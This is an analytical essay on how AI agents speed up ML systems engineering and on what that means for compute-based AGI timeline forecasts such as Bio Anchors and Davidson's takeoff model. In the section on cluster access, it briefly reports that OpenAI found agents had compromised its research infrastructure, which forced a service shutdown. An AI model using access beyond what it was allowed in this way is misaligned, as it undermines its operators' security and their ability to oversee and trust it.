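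The agent had hardware manuals and the source code of FlashAttention-4 to work from. Its gains were larger on kernels that people had probably tuned less. On a newer type of attention called GatedDeltaNet, its kernel ran up to 4.1 times as fast as the one in a public library. After 24 hours of work on each of three other kernels, its versions ran about 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast as the reference versions. It needed only 30 minutes to adapt its main kernel to a variant of attention that many models use. These are all NVIDIA's own measurements. They suggest that, for now, AI speeds up the most heavily tuned code by only a few per cent, but can bring many neglected kernels much closer to that standard.

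### An agent alone and an agent with a questioner

*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous run that went much worse. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had to write an attention kernel for NVIDIA's H200 chips that matched FlashAttention-3 in 26 settings, without using the standard kernel libraries. It had processed performance data, documentation, reference code, a store of lessons from earlier attempts and a menu of sixteen optimisations. For comparison, a person guided a second agent that had much simpler software around it. The person sent 40 messages, including 17 questions, and wrote none of the code.

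| | Autonomous agent | Agent with a human questioner |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed, with FlashAttention-3 as 1 | 0.48 | 1.13 |
| Speed in the worst setting | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Settings at least as fast as FlashAttention-3 | 0 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Hours of work to reach the best result | 45 | 41 |

The autonomous agent made all of its real progress in the first 35 of 133 steps. It wrote in its notes that one setting couldn't be improved because of the chip's limited supply of registers, the fastest storage on a processor, although FlashAttention-3 doesn't run into that limit. In each new session, it read such conclusions without the reasoning behind them and kept making small edits to the same design.

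The person guiding the run asked short questions, such as which settings were bringing down the average. The agent measured each setting and found that several still used a slow fallback program, which ran at about 1% of FlashAttention-3's speed. Replacing it raised the average from 0.44 to 0.96 in four hours. Later, the agent claimed it had reached the limit. Another question led it to examine the code that launches the kernel, where an unnecessary step was taking 2 to 5 microseconds on every call. After it removed that step, the average rose from 1.02 to 1.13.

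Oliaro and colleagues conclude that agents lack direction more than information. Their comparison can't establish that, because they ran each agent only once and the guided one had already spent two days on a related kernel. They also never tested the simpler software without a person, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the questions and how much from removing the notes and the menu. The person also used systems expertise to decide what to ask and when. Still, if 40 messages can make this much difference, a laboratory may need far fewer hours from its engineers and still depend on their judgment.

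The guided approach eventually produced a Blackwell kernel that was on average 46% faster than FlashAttention-4. It was only 7% faster than the fastest existing kernel in each setting, including NVIDIA's, so the reported speed-up depends heavily on the baseline.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic asks each of its new models to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

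Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The matrix multiplication that Leiserson and colleagues sped up 60,000-fold is an extreme example of code with room for improvement. On the more realistic workloads of *RSIBench-Infra*, the best agent's median speed-up was 1.33-fold. No laboratory should expect AI to make its main training run 52 times faster, because no run can exceed its chips' peak performance.

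The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code, and a rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months is large. The comparison with people is less clear because Anthropic doesn't report how much compute Claude used or what a team could do in a month, which is closer to how companies tune important code. The figures also come from Anthropic and concern its own products.

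### Finding the fault in a cluster

An agent optimizing a kernel can quickly test each change against a clear measure, the kernel's speed. When a cluster fails, there is no such measure to improve until someone finds the cause, which may be a chip, a cable, a library or the model itself. Reproducing the failure may take thousands of chips. OpenAI's engineers faced this kind of problem with the rare crash in the GPT-4.5 run.

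Even kernel work sometimes requires this kind of diagnosis. In a separate experiment, Oliaro and colleagues used an automated search to improve a Blackwell kernel, raising its speed from 29% to 78% of FlashAttention-4's. The search then stalled, although the kernel itself already needed fewer clock cycles than FlashAttention-4. After a person asked where the time was going, the agent profiled the whole call and found that the delay was outside the code the search had been improving. The program was waiting for data to be copied to or from the host processor, and fixing this closed the rest of the gap.

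There is some evidence that AI can also diagnose faults in large systems. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days. Anthropic chose this example to illustrate success, and Claude could reproduce the crash reliably, which makes a fault much easier to find. But the work was done on a real cluster, and a comparable case would have been hard to find a year earlier.

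OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports something similar, though without a controlled measurement. OpenAI staff say that coding agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell. Routine requests for help are probably the easiest part of this work, so the decline doesn't show how agents would cope with a fault that the experts can't explain.

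Anthropic also tested models' judgment during investigations. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It then asked models what they would have done next, and a separate Claude that could see how the session ended compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, gave the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This sample favours the models because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An engineer could therefore benefit a lot from a model's second opinion, but could still get worse results by letting it make every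 decision.

An agent also needs broad access to a cluster to repair it, which creates a security problem. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July 2026 it temporarily shut down the service that ran programs during training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. Handing engineering to AI therefore creates new engineering work for people, at least until they can trust the agents with that access.

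### Why faster tasks may not double the pace

Both companies now use AI for much of their engineering. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

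The effect on the whole company has been smaller. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of its pace. This is compatible with much larger gains on individual tasks. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, says that if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

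| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work goes 4 times faster | 52 times faster | It takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

If AI speeds up only half of the work, a laboratory can at most double its pace. The other half might include reviewing code, choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck, and OpenAI expects compute to limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink. The limit could rise if AI systems take over more of the remaining work. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed code change, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

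Agents still need people's help with longer tasks. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work. Yet in the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

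The intervention figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and left out those with unclear outcomes. An intervention could also be anything from a reminder to continue to a question that saves the project. Anthropic reports a more favorable figure. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's most open-ended programming tasks without the user having to correct it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also used an AI judge, and the two companies sort their tasks differently, so their figures don't contradict each other. Both show rapid improvement, but some of the work still needs an engineer.

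### Whether harnesses fade as models improve

Harnesses allow a related test of the bitter lesson. People design them by hand to make up for what models can't do, so better models should need them less.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared four elaborate published harnesses with a single long session of an ordinary coding agent, which could read and write files, run programs and do little else. Each system had 24 hours and one GPU to build the best model it could for machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. With the model GLM 5.2, the plain session earned a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, and the best harness earned one in 47.1%. No harness significantly beat the plain session with any of the strongest models tested.

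They also added pieces of a typical harness one at a time. Letting the model run its own code, instead of only writing text, had by far the largest effect. Different rules for choosing which solution to improve next made no significant difference. Using more agents didn't help either, and letting them send messages to one another made the results much worse:

| Setup, on 14 competitions | Competitions with a medal |
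|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% |
| One agent that can delegate to helpers | 45.2% |
| Three agents in parallel | 52.4% |
| Three agents in parallel that exchange messages | 33.3% |

The parallel agents shared one machine, so they may have slowed each other down. With better hardware, teams of agents might do better.

The weakest model in the main comparison, Gemma 4 31B, did better on average with one of the elaborate harnesses, although the margins of error overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues take this as a sign that training gradually replaces hand-built scaffolding, and they cite Sutton. The plain session also used more compute in place of human design, because it reprocessed its whole history at every turn. This brought the estimated cost of running the model to $12.12, compared with $1.95 for one of the harnesses. The difference is small compared with the cost of a day on the GPU,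 which is $24 to $85.

NVIDIA's experience with kernels suggests the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues compared their self-directed agent with three systems that confine the model to fixed steps, and the agent did about 31% better than the best of them in the same time.

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, seem to contradict this. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The model was the same in both runs, so at least on this test, one of the strongest models available still gained 37 points from the software around it.

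The two findings are consistent if we separate basic equipment from detailed instructions. Brilliantov and colleagues also measured a very large gain from giving the model a place to run its code, and no further gain from telling it how to search. Managing the context, which means deciding what a model keeps in view during a long task, may also be basic equipment. But we can't tell from the two ARC scores which of OpenAI's features mattered, or whether the gap will shrink with the next model. To find out whether it shrinks, someone would have to run several generations of models with both harnesses.

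Systems engineering may still be needed even if harnesses are not. A harness compensates for a model's weaknesses, which training can remove, but cluster software deals with broken chips, slow links and limited memory, which remain however capable the model is. Better models can reduce the human work on cluster software only by doing that work themselves. None of the harness experiments tested whether they can, since each agent in the Kaggle study managed only one GPU.

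## What follows for timeline models built on compute

Many forecasts of advanced AI start from a trend in compute. The forecaster estimates how much training compute a future system would need, then extends the trend to find the year it reaches that amount. This method assumes, even if nobody states it, that engineers will keep getting useful work out of ever larger clusters, because the trend continues only if they do.

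The best-known timeline model built on compute is Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated when somebody could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

### How Bio Anchors computes a date

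The essayist Scott Alexander explains the calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022). It starts with the human brain, which has about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. If each fires about once a second and each firing counts as one operation, the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Cotra assumed an AI would need ten times as much, because human designs are often less efficient than evolved ones.

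That is the compute needed to run the system, and training takes far more. At about ten operations per parameter, the network would have 10<sup>15</sup> parameters, and Cotra used scaling laws to estimate how much compute training it would take. The estimate depends on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Training would take about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP if feedback comes within minutes, 10<sup>33</sup> if it takes hours, and 10<sup>36</sup> if it takes years.

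Cotra also made three estimates by other routes, and weighted all six by how plausible she found them:

| Anchor | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, feedback within minutes | 10<sup>30</sup> | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours | 10<sup>33</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within years | 10<sup>36</sup> | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5% |
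| All of animal evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| Human genome as the parameters | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |

The childhood figure is the brain's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second multiplied by the roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds before adulthood. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>20</sup> animals alive at any time and 10<sup>5</sup> FLOP per second per animal, treating every animal as a nematode worm.

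The other half of the calculation is what a developer can afford:

effective FLOP = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so a training run of 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and the FLOP needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and the cost to double every two years after that until it approached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

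We can work out a rough date from these figures. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the FLOP needed halve every 2.5 years, better algorithms make that equivalent to 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The 10<sup>33</sup> anchor is 625,000 times larger. The three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so the gap closes in about fifteen years, around 2040. Cotra's median is later than this estimate, partly because she put wide uncertainty around each anchor and assumed all three trends would eventually level off.

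### Where utilisation enters

The price of compute in a timeline model includes an often unstated assumption about utilisation, the share of hardware capacity that developers actually use. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on forecasting, reports that Cotra assumed developers would use about a third of that capacity. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* prefers her 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar to a later Epoch AI figure of 10<sup>18</sup> because the later figure makes no allowance for utilisation.

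A third was a reasonable guess, since it is close to the 34% implied by DeepSeek-V3's published figures. In the rough calculation above, lowering the guess to xAI's 11% would delay the date by about fourteen months, and raising it to 40% would bring the date forward by two or three months.

Forecasts of future compute prices also assume engineering work. Cotra thought FLOP per dollar might rise about 144-fold in twenty years. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she attributed a factor of 3 to better transistors, 6 to chips designed for deep learning and 8 to cheaper production and sales. The factor of 6 includes low-precision arithmetic and faster links between chips, which help only if somebody rewrites the training software to use them. A model that holds utilisation constant therefore assumes that engineers do this for every generation of chips.

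The formula has no term for staff, so it gives the same date for transformative AI whether a laboratory has a thousand engineers or none. Epoch AI, in a visual guide to the report, describes Cotra's approach as treating compute as a key bottleneck, which lets a forecaster use something measurable as a proxy. Cotra wasn't claiming that compute is enough, and on this view a company that can spend billions of dollars on a training run can also afford the people to carry it out.

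Cotra wrote that the proxy would overestimate the chance of transformative AI by a date such as 2025, because data, testing or regulation could hold developers back even if they could afford the compute, and a few years is not long to build the necessary infrastructure. She expected it to underestimate the chance for a date such as 2075, because by then somebody would probably have found another route. The difficulty of systems engineering fits her first warning well. xAI's trouble with utilisation lasted a few years, which matters much more to a forecast for 2030 than to one for the 2050s.

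### The report card

By early 2026 a median in the 2050s looked too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says current opinion puts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) between the late 2020s and the 2040s. AGI here means AI about as capable as a person at intellectual work. To find out what had gone wrong, he used a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared forecasts from a later model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, with Epoch AI's data on what happened. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's model.

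Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, but both ignored the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to improve efficiency by about 30% a year. Epoch's figure was 200%, a factor of 3.0 a year instead of 1.3.

Alexander writes that the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year and that it really grew 10.7 times. The 3.6 may be a slip, because he gives the same number for Epoch's measured growth in physical compute. Crox himself put the growth rate in Davidson's original model at about 2.5, which is also what Cotra's assumptions give for the years after 2025. The choice affects how much of the error comes from algorithms:

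| | If the forecast was 3.6 | If the forecast was 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured growth divided by forecast growth | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Part due to algorithmic progress | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Part due to physical compute | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Algorithmic share of the error, on a logarithmic scale | 77% | 58% |

Algorithmic progress was the main error either way.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading models from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The latest needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every sixteen months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because image recognition had a clear benchmark that many researchers could work on directly, whereas transformative AI might need progress on several problems at once.

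Her decision to go below 1.68 accounts for about 30% of the error, measured as the gap between 1.3 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale. The other 70% or so was already in the study. Alexander blames the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard targets. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the difficulty of the target.

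Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time, although his main complaint was that the forecast depended on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later objected that Cotra had used single values for the halving times instead of ranges. Alexander thinks ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on the halving times.

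The starting point is doubtful too. Cotra judged how far AI lagged behind the brain by comparing artificial devices with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays an observation by David Schneider-Joseph, one of the two researchers who modelled the limits on data movement, that most of these comparisons would have given about the same result twenty years earlier or later. But her estimate was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020, and twenty years of progress amounts to a factor of about 190 at her rate and more than three billion at Epoch's.

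### How much of the error engineering could explain

Systems engineering can't directly explain the largest part of the error, because faster kernels don't change measures based on FLOP. Hernandez and Brown used such a measure, as did Ho and colleagues, whose estimate of 2.8 times a year is close to the 3.0 in the report card.

One of the trends Cotra looked at did include engineering. Between 1996 and 2017, the time the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every thirteen months, a speedup of about 1.9 times a year. Because this trend measures running time, it includes gains from faster code as well as better methods. The rate is a little higher than the 1.68 times a year for image recognition, but the problems are too different for us to attribute the difference to engineering.

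Engineers could have contributed more to the error in physical compute. They may have raised utilisation, though Epoch's small sample suggested growth of only about 1.1 times a year, which would explain less than a tenth of the total error. They also made longer training runs practical by finding faults sooner and losing less work after each failure. Even if engineers caused the whole error in physical compute, their share of the total would be 23% with a forecast of 3.6 and 42% with a forecast of 2.5. Their true share must be smaller, since the error in physical compute also includes any misjudgement of prices and budgets.

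The engineers' indirect contribution may have been larger than their direct one. Most of the algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed appears only in large runs, so some of the measured threefold progress depended on the engineers who made those runs possible, though nobody has estimated how much.

This also means the two factors in effective compute are not independent. A forecaster who multiplies 3.6 by 3.0 for the next decade assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate even if clusters stop growing. If poor engineering limited the size of training runs, measured algorithmic progress might also slow.

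### One-off losses and growth rates

The size of a delay depends on whether bad engineering lowers the level of effective compute once or slows its growth. If a laboratory loses a factor *k* of its compute, and effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, it falls behind by

delay in years = log *k* / log *g*

A laboratory with an MFU of 11% instead of 40% gets 3.6 times less compute from the same chips. It makes up the difference in about six and a half months at the measured growth rate of 10.7 times a year, or in about a year at a rate of 3.6 times a year. Faster growth shortens the delay caused by a given loss, but a company six months behind in a fast-moving field may lose more customers than one a year behind in a slow one.

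Growth rates matter much more over long distances. Suppose that AGI needs a million times the effective compute of today's best models:

| | 10.7 times a year | 3.6 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay if MFU is 11% instead of 40% | 6.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Time to grow a millionfold | 5.8 years | 10.8 years | 15.1 years |
| The same, if utilisation falls 20% every year | 6.4 years | 13.1 years | 19.9 years |

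In this example, the error in the forecast growth rate therefore shifts the timeline by at least five years, compared with about half a year for xAI's poor utilisation.

The last row describes an industry whose engineers can't keep up as its clusters grow, so utilisation falls by 20% a year. This adds only about seven months at the fastest growth rate, even though a laboratory that began at 40% utilisation would end up below 10%. It adds more than two years at a growth rate of 3.6, partly because utilisation has longer to fall. The same laboratory would then end up at about 2%, and companies would surely stop buying chips and hire more engineers by that point.

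Some decline in utilisation is plausible even if the engineers do nothing wrong. At Epoch's rates, a millionfold rise in effective compute includes a rise of about 1,750-fold in physical compute. Epoch tentatively estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a rise of that size would mean a run of nearly 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected utilisation to start falling at about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with 2024 hardware and methods, a level that growth of 3.6 times a year would reach in less than two and a half years. The 20% in the table is only an illustration.

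A bottleneck that stops clusters from growing would delay AGI more than one that leaves chips idle. If physical compute could grow only twofold a year because nobody could keep larger clusters running, and algorithms still improved threefold, the millionfold rise would take 7.7 years. If algorithmic progress also dropped to twofold because the best methods need scale, it would take ten. Forecasters asking whether engineering will delay AGI should therefore focus less on today's utilisation figures than on how fast laboratories can increase the size of the runs they can complete.

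### Models that include labour

Bio Anchors takes its growth rates as given, so it can't represent a shortage of engineers or a sudden abundance of automated ones. Davidson's 2023 model can to some extent. It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. His best guess, according to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, is that the second system needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the first.

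At 2.5 times a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes ten years. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expected the transition to take about three, because growth speeds up in his model as investors spend more once AI is clearly valuable and AI systems do a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms.

The growth model is semi-endogenous, meaning that progress depends on research effort but ideas become harder to find. For software, Davidson assumed that each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so if inputs grow by a factor *n* a year, efficiency grows by *n*<sup>1.25</sup>. Crox used this relation to fit the model to Epoch's data and found that inputs would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year to produce threefold annual progress.

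We can use the same relation to see what scarce or plentiful engineers would do, if physical compute keeps growing 3.6 times a year:

| Annual growth in research inputs | Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 6 times | 7.7 years |
| 2.4 times | 3.0 times | 10.8 times | 5.8 years |
| 4 times | 5.7 times | 20 times | 4.6 years |

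The first row could describe a laboratory that can't hire enough skilled people, and the last row could describe one that has automated much of their work. The table treats all research inputs alike, though, and the evidence is too weak to tell whether compute and researchers are strong substitutes or strong complements. If they are complements, a shortage of chips for experiments would soon limit what automated engineers could do, and the last row would be too optimistic.

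Once AI systems do all the research, better algorithms also add research labour, because the same chips can run more copies or more capable ones. Suppose this labour is the only input and grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. With Davidson's value of 1.25, each doubling of efficiency would take about 13% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take as long as 5.8 doublings at the initial pace. With a value of 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and ten would take as long as 25 at the initial pace. Crox cites research by Epoch that supports values around 1.25, but a fairly small error in this number could change whether the feedback loop accelerates or slows down.

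The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research contributes little until AI can do almost all of that research. In Crox's main scenario, people still do most of the important work when AI has automated 20% or even 50% of AI research, and the pace rises sharply only after automation passes 80%. By the same logic as Amdahl's law, if AI writes kernels but people still have to diagnose failed clusters, the time spent on diagnosis limits how fast research can go.

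Davidson's definition of automation also covers some engineering. He counts a task as automatable only if an organisation could profitably make the necessary changes to its software and working methods within a year. But his model has no delay between inventing a better algorithm and using it in a newly trained system. It allows a year for new chips to reach production, but no time for engineers to adapt training software to them. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining software and methods before it released Muse Spark, so omitting such delays makes the transition look somewhat faster than it would be.

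Crox's revised forecast shows how much these models depend on the compute they assume full automation requires. Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, though Alexander mentions only putting in Epoch's numbers, which he writes brings AGI forward to 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the effective compute required from 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>, because he judged that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. His central scenario, which also allows for some slowing in compute and algorithmic progress, reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028. The 2030 figure is the mean of his forecasts, which run from 2026 in an aggressive scenario to 2035 in a conservative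 one.

So fixing the growth rates alone would not have made the older model match today's forecasts. Crox's 2.5% is a judgement based on a few benchmarks, and he says it is hard to ground empirically. That figure lowered the requirement by a factor of 5,000, whereas raising MFU from 40% to a perfect 100% would give a laboratory only 2.5 times as much compute. Uncertainty about how much AI can already automate therefore matters far more to this forecast than uncertainty about utilisation.

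### Forecasting from what AI can do

Other forecasters start from measured abilities instead of a required number of FLOP. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the AI Futures team, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself when its horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months. Alexander cautions that the equivalent figure on METR's graph might be quite different, since METR's tasks don't translate perfectly into real work.

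In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its current tasks can reliably measure. Reaching three weeks of full-time work, or about 120 hours, would take about three more doublings, and reaching three months, or about 500 hours, would take about five. If the horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, that would take about 12 months for the first and 20 for the second.

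A forecast of this kind needs no assumption about MFU because the past trend already includes whatever engineers contributed, along with chips, data and algorithms. For the same reason, the forecaster can't tell from the trend what would happen if one of them fell behind. If a shortage of engineering lengthened the doubling time from four months to six, the two dates would slip to about 17 and 30 months. If automated engineers shortened it to three, the dates would come forward to about 9 and 15 months.

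Time horizons also reflect a source of progress that Bio Anchors left out. From 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, which uses more compute each time the model runs. Alexander points to a bend in the trend at about that time. Cotra's formula counts only training compute, so it omits this gain and the work of the engineers who make long answers affordable. A company with poor training utilisation but excellent software for serving models could do better than the formula implies.

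### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1988 that machines would match the brain's computing power, and so its intelligence, between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had wrongly assumed that people with a given amount of compute would know how to turn it into a given result, and that Cotra had repeated the mistake with larger numbers.

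*Biological Anchors* illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, measures its diameter and calculates when shipbuilders could build a ship that large. Ships were getting bigger, but space travel needed rockets.

Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from a method nobody had yet found. He suspected that if developers simply enlarged GPT-3's design, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. He also thought AGI would come sooner than Cotra's median, because researchers would look for a better method if the current one was going to take until the 2050s.

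Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report as an attempt to pinpoint a date. In his view, it gave something closer to an upper bound. If developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force in some year, AGI should arrive by about then, whether they use that method or find a cheaper one first. The argument doesn't require deep learning to be the method that succeeds. He also considered Moravec's prediction impressive because most people in 1988 gave no thought to human-level AI.

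Karnofsky thought that something not too different from GPT-3's design would be a strong contender if developers had enough compute and "decades more time to produce new innovations and environments". His upper bound therefore assumes decades of human work, including systems engineering, as well as compute. Critics who stress engineering can accept the bound and still object when somebody applies the same reasoning to a date four years away, because four years doesn't allow the extra time that made the bound safe.

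Events since then have partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Alexander argues that scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, which supports Cotra's method. Models have also improved far beyond GPT-3, through changes in design as well as scale. One reply to Alexander was that reasoning at length is the kind of unforeseen change Yudkowsky had in mind, but Alexander considers it too small to count. Yudkowsky has done better on timing so far, since current forecasts are much closer to his expectations than to 2052. Nobody has built AGI yet, so Karnofsky's upper bound remains untested.

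If Yudkowsky is right that AGI needs a new method, much of today's specialised software could lose its value. Kernels for attention and schedules for mixture-of-experts models might be of little use to a different kind of network, and the first laboratory to find the method would have to rebuild its systems software, perhaps for chips that don't suit the method. Hooker's history of neural networks suggests that this could take many years, although companies now have a much stronger reason to pay for it than they did in the 1980s. If Karnofsky is right that something like the present method would suffice, the existing software carries over and engineers mainly have to extend it to larger clusters. A one-year delay would then hardly matter to a forecast made 32 years ahead, as Cotra's was, but it would add a quarter to the wait for someone who, in 2026, expects AGI in 2030.
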